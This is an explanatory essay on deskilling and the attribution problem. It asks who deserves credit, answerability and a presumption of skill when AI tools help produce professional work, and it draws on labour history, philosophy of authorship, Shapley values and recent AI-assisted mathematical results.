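# Deskilling and the Attribution Problem: Who Did the Work When an Automated Tool Produced the Result?

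## What is deskilling, and why does it matter who did the work?

Deskilling is the loss of skill that follows when a machine, a program or a new way of organising work takes over something people used to do themselves. Writers on factories and offices have long argued about it, and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended the argument to medicine, law, accounting and other professions. The attribution problem is the difficulty of saying who performed a task when a tool produced some or all of the output. The two are best studied together because good output can hide a loss of skill. A firm that sees only finished documents cannot easily tell whether the people who sign them could still write one unaided.

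*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 45% of American workers used AI for their work at least once a month, and 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that use was heaviest in management and professional jobs, though in most occupations fewer than half of workers had adopted it. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

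### A job that needs less skill, a person who has less

"Deskilling" has two meanings, and writers often mix them. In the first, a job is deskilled when automation leaves humans with work that requires less skill than the original job did. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) uses the word this way and describes a 2022 experiment in which Campero and colleagues had 200 programmers rebuild a web page, half of them using a language model (a program that generates text) to write the code. The programmers with the model finished about 30% faster. The researchers then gave the same task and model to 50 people who were not programmers, and 95% of them finished in about the time the professionals took. The model let more people do the job without any programmer forgetting anything, and Campero and colleagues expected the job's pay to fall as a result.

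The other meaning concerns a person. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, define deskilling as the decline of a person's existing skills from practising them less. Crowston and Bolici describe an accounting case, taken from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, that fits this meaning. A company relied on a highly automated accounting package, and in time its accountants could no longer carry out one process without it. The loss had little chance to show until the company replaced the package with a less automated one, and disruption followed.

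El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, use both meanings in consecutive sentences, first for a task that requires less skill and then for doctors whose independent reasoning erodes. The two are easy to confuse because a job that stops requiring a skill also stops giving people practice in it. But either can happen alone. A worker may maintain a skill her job no longer needs or, like the accountants, lose one that the job turns out to still need, which is more worrying. The definition doesn't settle how much skill people lose, which has to be measured, or whether the loss wrongs anyone, which is an ethical question.

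Researchers also disagree about what causes deskilling. Natali and colleagues reviewed the medical literature and found that some papers treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as a consequence. Both could be true, since a doctor who relies too much on the tool may lose skill and then have more reason to rely on it.

### Skills that never form, and skills that form wrongly

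Unlike deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire one because a tool did the practice tasks. Natali and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) explains it through a patient with chest pain. Of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain in the United States, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had causes outside the heart. So the young doctor's first job is to think of several possible explanations and order them, which doctors call making a differential. If a model supplies that list every time, the trainee gets practice comparing explanations but not producing them.

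A researcher can detect deskilling by comparing an experienced doctor's current skill with her earlier skill. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier level to measure against, so the researcher has to compare her with trainees who learned without the tool, or with a standard fixed in advance. An employer who has neither may mistake her for an ordinary beginner.

Mis-skilling is a third risk, in which a person learns the tool's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes it as acquiring or reinforcing distorted competence by uncritically accepting wrong or biased output, and points to clinicians who dropped a correct first judgement after bad advice from the AI. That evidence is a little weaker than the definition requires, because a single changed judgement doesn't show that a clinician has learned the error. To show that, a researcher would have to find the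 clinician repeating it on later cases with the tool switched off.

These problems don't divide neatly by age, because mis-skilling can happen at any point in a career and one person's expertise is uneven. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may still meet a presentation for which she has only a weak mental picture of the illness, or none. She is then close to being a trainee again, and a tool that does the reasoning for her can stop her from developing that picture.

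### Braverman and the planning of work

Most of the older debate concerns jobs and goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). The prevailing view at the time, which Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and others had set out in 1960, was that new technology demands ever more skill and responsibility from workers. Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter who had become a publisher, argued that it was demanding less of both from most workers, and that management wanted this.

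His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist of Taylor's day started from a drawing and decided how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in the use of a lathe alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed. In 1880 he began experiments at the Midvale Steel Company that lasted twenty-six years, took between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. The experiments produced a special slide rule that gave the best combination of these variables for each step. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions based on the experiments instead of using their own judgement.

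Braverman drew three principles from this. First, managers collect workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. Second, they move planning off the shop floor and into an office. Third, they use their monopoly on that knowledge to specify each step of the work and how long it may take. He called the removal of planning the "separation of conception from execution" and considered it the key to the whole system. He avoided the more common phrase about mental and manual labour because office work can be split in the same way, with a few people deciding and many carrying out. His argument can therefore also be applied to lawyers, although his book is about machine work.

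The motive for deskilling was cost. Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, had observed in 1832 that an employer who divides a job into parts can buy exactly the skill each part needs, instead of paying a craftsman's wage for the easy parts. Taylor said openly that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Monthly Review, whose press published Braverman's book, applies the same reasoning to present-day automation in *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*.

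The main objection to the deskilling thesis is that new technology creates skilled work as well as destroying it. Taylor himself argued that a planning department needs planners, and that a labourer can rise to work once done by a machinist. Braverman granted that some workers do rise while an industry is growing. But he held that their promotions mask a long decline for the working class as a whole, because the people who fill the simplified jobs come from farms or from abroad, never knew the craft, and accept the work as it is. He added that the standard for what counts as "skill" falls over generations. He is probably partly right, but this makes the thesis hard to test, because a defender can attribute any measured rise in skill to a falling standard.

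Later critics in what sociologists call the labour process debate complained that Braverman made too much of deskilling and neglected reskilling, as John Bellamy Foster relates in his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book. Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of a paper mill, cited by Crowston and Bolici, supports the critics. Automation there let production workers who had handled single functions control much more of the process, so their jobs required more skill and they took over some of their managers' work. Recent data from firms are mixed. Chinese companies that reported using AI hired more people without a college education, while another study found that technologies that displace skills were associated with more varied and complex jobs, mostly for workers who were already highly skilled.

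So Braverman's general law does not hold, but a weaker version is still useful. Whether a tool deskills a job depends partly on the task and partly on what managers want from the tool. The way to find out is to look at who is left doing the planning.

### One memo, three questions

In Taylor's machine shop, it was clear who did the planning because the planners worked in a separate room and left written records. A professional using a language model can hand over the planning, the execution or both, and take them back an hour later. The finished work may then carry a single name that doesn't show who did which part.

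Suppose a partner in a law firm asks a junior lawyer for a memo on whether a client can end a supply contract early and what that would cost. She gives the contract to a model, which drafts the memo. She edits the draft, signs it and sends it to the partner, who tells her it is excellent work. The partner is attributing the memo to her, and people make such attributions for at least three different purposes.

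One purpose of asking who did the work is to give credit, meaning the praise, reward or standing that a person deserves or receives for a good result. A partner deciding her bonus wants to know how much of the memo's quality came from her. She may have found the termination clause that the model overlooked, or she may have only moved some commas.

Another reason to ask who did the work is to establish answerability, meaning who must explain, defend and correct it. A client who loses money on the memo's advice needs a person to go to, and hardly cares who composed which sentence. The junior lawyer has to answer for the memo because she signed it, whether or not others in the firm must too.

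People also treat an attribution as evidence of skill. Next month the partner may need someone to negotiate a similar contract in person, with no time to consult a model. The memo interests him only as a sign of how well she would do that.

Ordinary speech uses one phrase for all of these purposes because the answer is often the same person for each, but the answers can differ. If the partner learns that the model wrote nearly everything, he may take back his praise, but she still has to correct the memo if a figure is wrong. If she noticed that the model had worked from a superseded version of the contract, she saved the client from a serious mistake and deserves credit for that. Catching the error shows that she reads carefully, but it doesn't show whether she can draft. If she is a gifted drafter who was tired and passed the model's text along almost unread, she has the skill but deserves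 little praise. A practice memo that she writes alone in a training exercise is good evidence of skill, even though no client will ever hold her responsible for it.

A firm can therefore settle who answers for a piece of work and leave the other questions open. It can easily write a rule that whoever signs the work must answer for it, but the signature does not prove that the signer had the ability to do it. Before such tools existed, a signature was fairly good evidence of ability, at least for someone working alone, because a person who could not analyse a contract had no easy way to produce a competent analysis of one.

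### Performance with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the tool. Suppose an examiner marks memos by two junior lawyers out of 100. Working alone, the first scores 80 and the second 45. With a model, they score 88 and 84. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 4, so a partner who reads only their assisted memos will think the two lawyers are nearly equal in skill.

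The numbers are invented, but studies have found the same pattern. Crowston and Bolici report on 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 14% more issues an hour. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. In an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, those who had done worse on a first writing task gained most from ChatGPT, and most participants seem to have used its text with little or no editing.

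Some tools don't narrow the gap between more and less skilled workers. In a study of people who assign billing codes to medical records, the more experienced coders gained more because they could judge the system's suggestions faster. You could therefore still infer something about a coder's skill from the assisted output. This seems to depend on whether workers have to check each suggestion against what they already know. When they can accept a fluent draft as it stands, the output reveals less about their own ability.

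A gain in assisted performance also doesn't show whether unassisted performance has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It may have risen if the user learned from the tool's examples. Users' own impressions are of limited help. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in mental effort. Perhaps they now put the effort into checking, but a survey answer cannot show how well they check.

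Unassisted performance still matters where the tool may be withdrawn or replaced, as the accountants in the earlier case discovered. It also matters where the worker's remaining job is to catch the tool's mistakes, because she then needs some knowledge that did not come from the tool. For some tasks it no longer matters, since the tool will always be there, and nobody tests an accountant on long division. *Flight rules for clinical AI* warns of training that produces clinicians who are "competent at using AI rather than understanding patients". Such clinicians' records could look good until the AI got a case wrong.

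The junior lawyer's memo is a sample of how she performs with a model's help. To find out how she performs without it, the partner will have to give her a contract to work on without the model, or ask her to defend a clause aloud. Asking her to defend a clause would also fairly test whether she can meet the responsibility she accepted by signing.

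## When a tool produces the result, who performed the task?

The partner who praised the junior lawyer's memo assumed that she had performed the task. A model wrote the draft, and she edited and signed it, so whether he was right depends on what counts as performing a task. At least four tests are plausible: whether her actions made a difference to the result, whether she directed the work, whether the work succeeded because of her own competence, and whether she can defend the result. These tests nearly always give the same answer when a lawyer writes a memo alone, but can give different answers when she writes it with a model.

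### Four tests of one memo

On the causal test, a person performed a task to the extent that her actions changed the result. To apply it, the partner imagines the same week without those actions. He would have had no memo without the junior lawyer, since nobody else gave the contract to the model. But he would also have had no memo without the technician who installed the software, and nobody thinks the technician wrote it. Comparing the memo the lawyer sent with the model's draft is more useful. She had almost no effect on the result if she only moved some commas, but if she noticed that the model had used a superseded version of the contract, she was responsible for most of the improvement from bad advice to good.

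The causal test goes wrong when there is a backup. Suppose the firm runs a second model over every memo, and that model would have caught the superseded contract an hour later. Removing the lawyer would then make no difference to the result, even though she caught the error. The test is a better measure of how much the firm depended on her than of who did the work.

Direction and control are different from difference-making. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that a person is the author of a work only if her judgement and reasons shape how it develops, however few of the steps she carries out herself. Cao starts from "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, which requires a system to respond to the reasons of the people in charge of it. But someone making something rarely has all her reasons at the start, so Cao requires that her reasons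 can form and change as she works, that she reflects on them before adopting them, that they alter the course of the work, and that she can reject the system's default direction. Cao regards such control as necessary but not sufficient for authorship.

Suppose the junior lawyer pasted in the contract with the partner's question and kept the structure that came back. The model then determined which clauses the memo treated as important, their order, and how cautious it sounded, so she directed very little. Suppose instead that halfway through she realised the client would rather renegotiate than leave, and told the model to rebuild the memo around the threat of termination. Even if that instruction were only one sentence long, she would have determined the memo's structure. The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much someone directed the work because, as Cao points out, a person can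 enter many of them and choose the final version while mostly picking among possibilities the system supplied.

The competence test comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who described an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and "apt" if it hits because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target by luck.

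A memo can be correct without being apt in much the same way. Suppose a memo correctly tells the client to give sixty days' notice. If the lawyer checked the notice period against the contract, she would have caught a wrong figure, so the memo is correct partly because of her competence. If she meant to check but forgot, she is still competent and the memo is still correct, but her competence does not explain why it is correct. Anyone applying this test also has to say which competence they mean, such as checking or drafting.

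Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, give a reason not to infer competence from the finished work. Two systems are "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, however they do it. "Strong equivalence" also requires their processes to match on features such as trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty, and judging which problems are worth pursuing. An assisted user's output may match a competent practitioner's even though she bypassed the activity that would have made her competent. Richardson and colleagues also make the much more contentious claim that intelligence is this process. The partner doesn't need to accept that claim, only that two equally good memos can come from people who did very different things.

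Finally, he could ask her to defend the memo, for example by explaining why she relies on clause 14 and not clause 9, or what would change if the supplier had already missed a delivery. Someone who can answer such questions understands the memo, but she may have gained that understanding by studying the draft for an evening after the model wrote it. People who did the work can also fail the test, since a skilled negotiator may be unable to say how she knew when to stop talking. A good defence is strong evidence that a person understands the result and can correct it, but weaker evidence that she produced it.

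How strictly people apply these tests depends on what they think the tool is. For example, people don't expect a photographer to show that she could have drawn the scene.

### Camera and calculator

The oldest view of tools is that whoever uses them did the work. An engineer who sizes a beam with a calculator has sized the beam. Photography is a better precedent for language models, because people once denied that photographers made anything. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde argued before the United States Supreme Court that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction and has no author. The Court disagreed, because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

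On this view, a language model is another machine that carries out what a person conceives, and the present unease will pass as it did with cameras. A photographer does not decide the position of every leaf on a tree, but she looks at the picture and keeps it or throws it away. A lawyer can do the same with a model's draft, even though the model, unlike a calculator, settles points the lawyer never considered.

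The comparison works less well when most of the quality of the result comes from the tool. If two photographers use the same camera, the better one will usually take better pictures, so you can still judge the photographer partly by the pictures. The same was true of the medical coders in the previous section, since the experienced ones got more out of the software. For the professionals who handed in ChatGPT's text almost unedited, though, most of the quality came from the tool. Whether a model is an instrument is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer can change from one task to another.

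Even where the instrument view is right, producing a result with a tool doesn't show that a person could produce it without one. Sarony made the photograph of Wilde, but that is no evidence that he could draw him. Similarly, the junior lawyer may have produced the memo, with the model as her instrument, and still be unable to draft one without it.

### Ghostwriters and senior authors

A politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech commits herself to what it says. Reporters quote it as hers, but nobody infers that she writes well. On the delegate view, the lawyer who uses the model is in roughly the same position. This fits law firms rather well, because partners have long signed memos that junior lawyers drafted, and junior lawyers now delegate drafting to the model.

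Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, make the most careful case for this view as it applies to research papers. In their example, Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes the draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and references and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model instead of a postdoc. They argue that Smith is an author, and that Jones must therefore be one too because their contributions are identical, even if Jones did not write a word.

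The first premise rests on the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many journals use. An author must contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work or to its data, draft it or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Smith meets all four criteria. Hurshman and colleagues argue that an author need not write any of the text, because authorship in research is a technical notion that recognises many kinds of work. A 2021 paper on surgery and COVID-19 had more than 15,000 coauthors, and a rule that everyone must write would have excluded thousands of people who collected and interpreted its data. Hurshman and colleagues accept that other fields may need a different notion. In poetry the choice of words is much of the work, and in legal scholarship readers generally assume that every named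 author wrote some of the text.

One objection to the second premise is that Smith trains Charlie, while Jones trains nobody. Hurshman and colleagues agree that this loss of mentoring may justify discouraging the use of models, but they argue that it doesn't make Jones's contribution to the paper any smaller. They respond similarly to a worry about errors. Critical revision is one of the criteria for authorship, so a user who doesn't vet the draft is not an author. Vetting it may require more work than Smith does, because the user can't trust the model as Smith trusts a good postdoc and can't share accountability with it. They suggest that Jones may be more of an author than Smith in that respect.

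A deeper objection is that writing is communication, communication requires an intention to be understood, and a language model has no intentions. They reply that the human and the model together form a system that has an intention because the human has one. When Jones reads the text and assents to it as what she wants to say, she makes it hers. They grant that she is less of an author than someone who writes alone, and that she should disclose the model's part. But they think the comparison that matters is with Smith. They argue that journals should either accept Jones as an author or change their criteria in a way that would deny authorship to many senior researchers.

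The argument works for authorship as journals now define it, but it is less reassuring about skill. Smith can criticise Charlie's draft because she once wrote drafts herself. A junior lawyer who starts out supervising a model risks never developing that skill, a problem known as never-skilling. Hurshman and colleagues concede that relying heavily on models could plausibly weaken people's ability to examine texts critically as well as to write them. Smith and Jones also receive different credit for the same amount of work, since Smith is listed as last author behind Charlie and Jones as sole author. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they do not commit to a policy.

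### Working it out together

Some joint work has nobody in charge. In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman described "shared cooperative activity", in which each person intends that they act together, adjusts to what the other is doing, and is ready to help if the other gets stuck. Two people who write a song this way may be unable to say who wrote the chorus. There may be no answer, because every suggestion was a response to the one before.

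A person and a model can together reach an argument that neither started with. Suppose a lawyer suggests that a late delivery triggered a termination clause. The model finds an email in which the client seems to have excused the delay, and the lawyer then realises that the email covered only one shipment. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a computer science paper, reports that the researchers developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", an OpenAI model. The phrase doesn't attribute the ideas to either the researchers or the model, and perhaps nobody could do so.

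Bratman's collaborators have intentions. A model adjusts to what the lawyer does, and some AI agents offer help unasked, so their behaviour at least resembles parts of his account, but it is much more doubtful that a model intends anything. Cao attributes a model's apparent sense of direction to training data, system design and human feedback, and warns that experiencing an AI as a teammate does not make it one. Hurshman and colleagues take the middle position that a model can function as a coauthor without the inner features that make someone responsible. That would explain why credit for an idea is hard to divide, but it doesn't help to divide the blame, since the model cannot take any. The researchers who held those discussions with ChatGPT said they had themselves verified that everything in the paper was correct and original.

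### If the model is part of her mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the skull. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Clark and Chalmers held that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens elsewhere.

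Their example concerns a belief, but the same reasoning can apply to skills. Suppose that over three years a lawyer's score without the model falls from 80 to 45, while her score with it stays at 88. On the ordinary view, she has lost 35 points of skill. On the extended view, the skill belongs to a mind that includes the model, and that mind still scores 88, so she has lost none. She would lose a skill only if someone cut off her access to the model, which would be more like an injury than like forgetting. As long as she has access, the attribution problem also disappears, because the work she does with the model is entirely hers.

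Counting a model as part of its user's ability is consistent with how we treat other tools. We don't think a lawyer is bad at law because she looks up statutes, or bad at arithmetic because she needs a pencil. Anyone who wants to exclude the model has to point to some difference other than its being outside the user's head.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it, since a thing can be tightly connected to a mind and still be outside it. The model is also a poor match for Otto's notebook. Otto consults his notebook constantly, reaches it easily and trusts it automatically, and he endorsed each entry before he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this endorsement was essential. The lawyer hasn't endorsed the contents of a draft she hasn't read. She would be careless to trust drafts as automatically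 as Otto trusts his notebook, but if she checks them against the contract, she is treating the model as an outside source. A defender can answer that people double-check their own arithmetic too, so her need to check weakens the comparison without refuting it.

The user also has limited control over the model. It may be drafting for the supplier's lawyer at the same moment, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. Cao observes that a user can call on a model's abilities without commanding them, and that she may not keep them once she loses access. The accountants in the earlier case learned this when their company replaced the software.

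But even if the extended view is correct, the partner still wants to know how she would do in a negotiation where she can't consult the model. He would have to ask about the part of her mind that comes to the meeting, and the answer would still be 45. The view changes how he describes the loss but doesn't reduce it in that meeting.

### Dividing the credit for a memo

If the lawyer and the tool both contributed, we naturally want to measure how much each contributed. Suppose an examiner marks three versions of a memo out of 100. The lawyer's own version scores 40, the tool's scores 70, and their joint version scores 90. How much of the 90 should we credit to the lawyer?

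If we start with the tool and add the lawyer second, she raises the score from 70 to 90, so her share is 20. If we start with a blank page, which scores nothing, and add her first, her share is 40. The shares differ because the two contributions overlap. The separate scores add up to 110, but the lawyer and the tool reach only 90 together, so 20 points could have come from either one, and whichever we add first gets the credit for them.

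The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of splitting such totals in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what she adds, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. Two contributors can join in two orders, which gives:

- Lawyer: ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 70) = 30
- Tool: ½ × (70 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 60

The orders are imaginary and don't depend on who worked on the memo first. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, contributors who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares. Third, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. Fourth, if there are two separate tasks, a contributor's share of the combined total is the sum of their shares in each.

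Now suppose the lawyer loses skill. Alone she scores only 20, and with the tool she scores 80.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 40 | 20 |
| Tool alone | 70 | 70 |
| Both together | 90 | 80 |
| Lawyer's share, added last | 20 | 10 |
| Lawyer's share, added first | 40 | 20 |
| Lawyer's Shapley share | 30 | 15 |

Her Shapley share has halved, but the joint score has fallen by only a ninth, to 80. That is still twice what she first scored alone, so a partner who remembers her early, unassisted memos would think she had improved a great deal.

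The Shapley share does not measure skill, though. In the first column, if a new version of the tool scored 80 alone and the joint score stayed at 90, the lawyer would add 10 if she came last and 40 if she came first. Her share would drop from 30 to 25, even though she could still do everything she could do before. The partner needs her score alone to see whether she has lost skill.

Everyone could agree on these scores and still disagree about what she deserves. A firm that pays for the tool whether or not she works there will want to start from 70 and say that she adds 20. She can answer that she could write memos before the firm bought the tool, so 40 of the points are hers. The Shapley average gives these two baselines equal weight, which is also a judgement about fairness. The firm might instead compare her with a replacement. If any other junior lawyer would score 88 with the same tool,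 she adds 2. More careful marking would not settle which baseline is right, because the disagreement is about what she is entitled to claim.

Some ways of assigning credit are still hard to defend. In July 2026, Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system had used the same model in different ways. Suppose that either effort would have been enough by itself. If we credit each effort only with what it adds once the other is in place, nobody gets any credit for solving the problem. Under the Shapley rule, each effort gets half the credit.

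It is also unclear who, if anyone, should get credit for the tool's 60 points. Hurshman and colleagues note that a language model has no interests and so cannot benefit from credit. The developer, the firm that pays for the tool, or the people whose writing was used to train it might claim the points. Cao stresses that a model's abilities rest on what people have collectively written and made. "The tool alone" is therefore a convenient label for the work of a great many people.

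### Two results from November 2026

Some of this is easier to see in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so the quality of the result is not in dispute, and some mathematicians have been unusually frank about who did what.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement. Alpöge wrote that he had pointed the work toward combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and then toward the right analogous situation. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He said that one of Claude's suggestions, about the length of a chain of constructions called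 theta lifts, was enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

By his own account, Alpöge directed the early work and much less of the later work. The choice of approach seems to have succeeded through his competence, and the later steps through Claude's. His causal contribution is harder to judge because nobody has published a comparable attempt by either of them alone, so two of the three scores needed for a Shapley division are missing. Others also contributed. The timeline in his announcement, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, begins with a result from OpenAI.

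The case is stranger when it comes to defending the result. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks that finished without errors, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word that the proof is correct. Explaining why it is correct is harder. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of AI tools, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

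The collaborator model fits the early weeks of this work best, and Alpöge writes "Claude and I". Later, Claude was more like a delegate doing work its supervisor could no longer review. The instrument model fits badly because Alpöge did not make some of the decisive choices. The extended-mind view would make the whole proof his, including the parts he says he does not yet understand.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An earlier method ran in time proportional to the size of the network but relied on random choices, and the best method without them was very slightly slower. The new algorithm runs in proportional time without random choices. Aaronson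 (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this was a huge open problem for decades and that his wife spent roughly two years on it. The three researchers used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Aaronson quotes them as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the result.

The tests give almost the opposite results here. Khanna, Putterman and Song directed little of the discovery, and the main ideas don't reflect their competence. But they verified and simplified the algorithm, which took skill, so they can presumably explain it. Even the senior-author analogy is a stretch for them, because Professor Jones gave her model a thesis and a structure. Under the medical journals' criteria, which don't bind computer scientists, they would clearly meet the requirements for revision,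 approval and accountability but might fail the one for conception. Their part was closer to that of a mathematician who writes up a colleague's discovery.

Their statement is believable partly because they had good reason to claim more credit, though even honest people can misremember where an idea came from. The statement also doesn't show that they have lost any skill. They could check and simplify the algorithm because they already knew the field. A student who started out with 6.2 Astra might get the same ideas from it but be unable to do the checking and simplifying that the three of them did.

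## Does a worker deserve less credit for work done with a tool?

Khanna, Putterman and Song said that a model had supplied the main ideas for their algorithm, and so turned down praise that many readers would have given them. A junior lawyer whose bonus depends on a memo may be less open about a model's help. Even if she tells the partner exactly what the model did, he still has to decide whether she deserves less credit than if she had written the memo alone.

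A tool may let a worker work less, but effort alone can't determine how much credit she deserves. A surgeon who finishes an operation in one hour doesn't deserve less credit than a colleague who needs three. To say when a machine's help should reduce a worker's credit, we first need to know what earns credit.

### What automation does to achievement

In 2021, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm examined whether automated work can still be meaningful. They thought achievement was a large part of what makes work meaningful. They began with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion, who lost 4–1 in 2016 to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. He retired in 2019 because he felt that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

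Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four variables, two of which are the value of the output and the worker's causal contribution. Curing a disease counts for more than stapling papers because its output is more valuable. The causal contribution must be significant and not lucky, so someone who buys a winning lottery ticket causes her own wealth but doesn't achieve it. The competence test in the previous section similarly requires a memo to be right because of the lawyer's skill.

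Danaher and Nyholm also consider how much effort, time, attention or stress the work took. This includes the years of training behind the fast surgeon's skill, so she still deserves credit even though she may find the operation easy. These burdens must not be arbitrary. Typing a memo with one finger takes more effort but earns no extra credit, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. The last variable is whether the person acted voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm give this less weight, because someone who ran a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something.

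When a machine takes over a whole job, people can no longer achieve anything in that job. More often, the machine takes over only some of the tasks, and people supervise it, maintain it, or follow its instructions. The table applies Danaher and Nyholm's argument to each of these three roles.

| | Supervising | Maintaining | Following orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the worker's own output | Mostly unchanged | Lower | Lower |
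| Non-lucky causal contribution | Lower if the machine makes the key choices | Lower | Lower |
| Costly commitment | Lower | Lower | Lower for planning, though physical effort may rise |
| Voluntariness | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Supervisors lose the least credit when tools take over work. Engineers who design a car have still designed it, even if robots build it. But AlphaGo found strategies that surprised its own programmers, so Danaher and Nyholm deny that the programmers were responsible in any meaningful sense for its winning moves. Maintenance workers are more like a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible without playing in it. Workers who follow a tool's orders no longer plan their own work. For example, an algorithm chooses the route an Amazon warehouse worker walks, and Uber's software finds customers for its drivers.

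One could object that automation often makes people work harder. Uber drivers, for example, may work longer hours to earn a decent wage and try harder to please passengers. Danaher and Nyholm answer that the longer hours may only show that the job has got worse, and that more effort on a less valuable task doesn't make up for losing a better one.

A lawyer using a language model can fill all three roles in an afternoon. She supervises when she tells it to rebuild the memo around renegotiation. She does maintenance when it stalls on a badly scanned contract and she has to retype a page. She follows orders if she then gets three missing schedules from the client on its instructions. A partner who knows only that she used AI therefore knows very little about how much she achieved.

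### Is the gap real?

Danaher and Nyholm called the result an "achievement gap", a valuable result that no human worker can claim as an achievement. They chose the phrase to match "responsibility gap", a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for because an automated system produced it. Daniel Tigard replied in the same year that the two are not alike. He agreed that automation may take away chances to achieve things, but denied that this leaves any gap.

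Tigard defines a responsibility gap as a case where it seems fitting to hold someone responsible, but there is nobody whom it is fitting to hold responsible. He finds no way to meet both conditions with praise. If it seems fitting to praise the supervisor of an automated warehouse, then we have found someone to praise. If we learn that she did almost nothing, praise no longer seems fitting. He compares this to getting a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend and then discovering that the friend's calendar sent it automatically, at which point you stop feeling that somebody deserves thanks for remembering.

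The argument seems to prove too much. When people learn that nobody could have foreseen a harm, they may also stop thinking that blame is fitting, and then responsibility gaps would disappear too. (Tigard has argued elsewhere that technology creates no responsibility gaps.) But the objection doesn't undermine his point that a victim may be left without an apology or compensation, while a partner who reads a fine memo and finds nobody to praise has lost almost nothing. The lawyer may have missed an opportunity, if she would have liked to write a fine memo herself, but that is different from there being praise with nobody to receive it.

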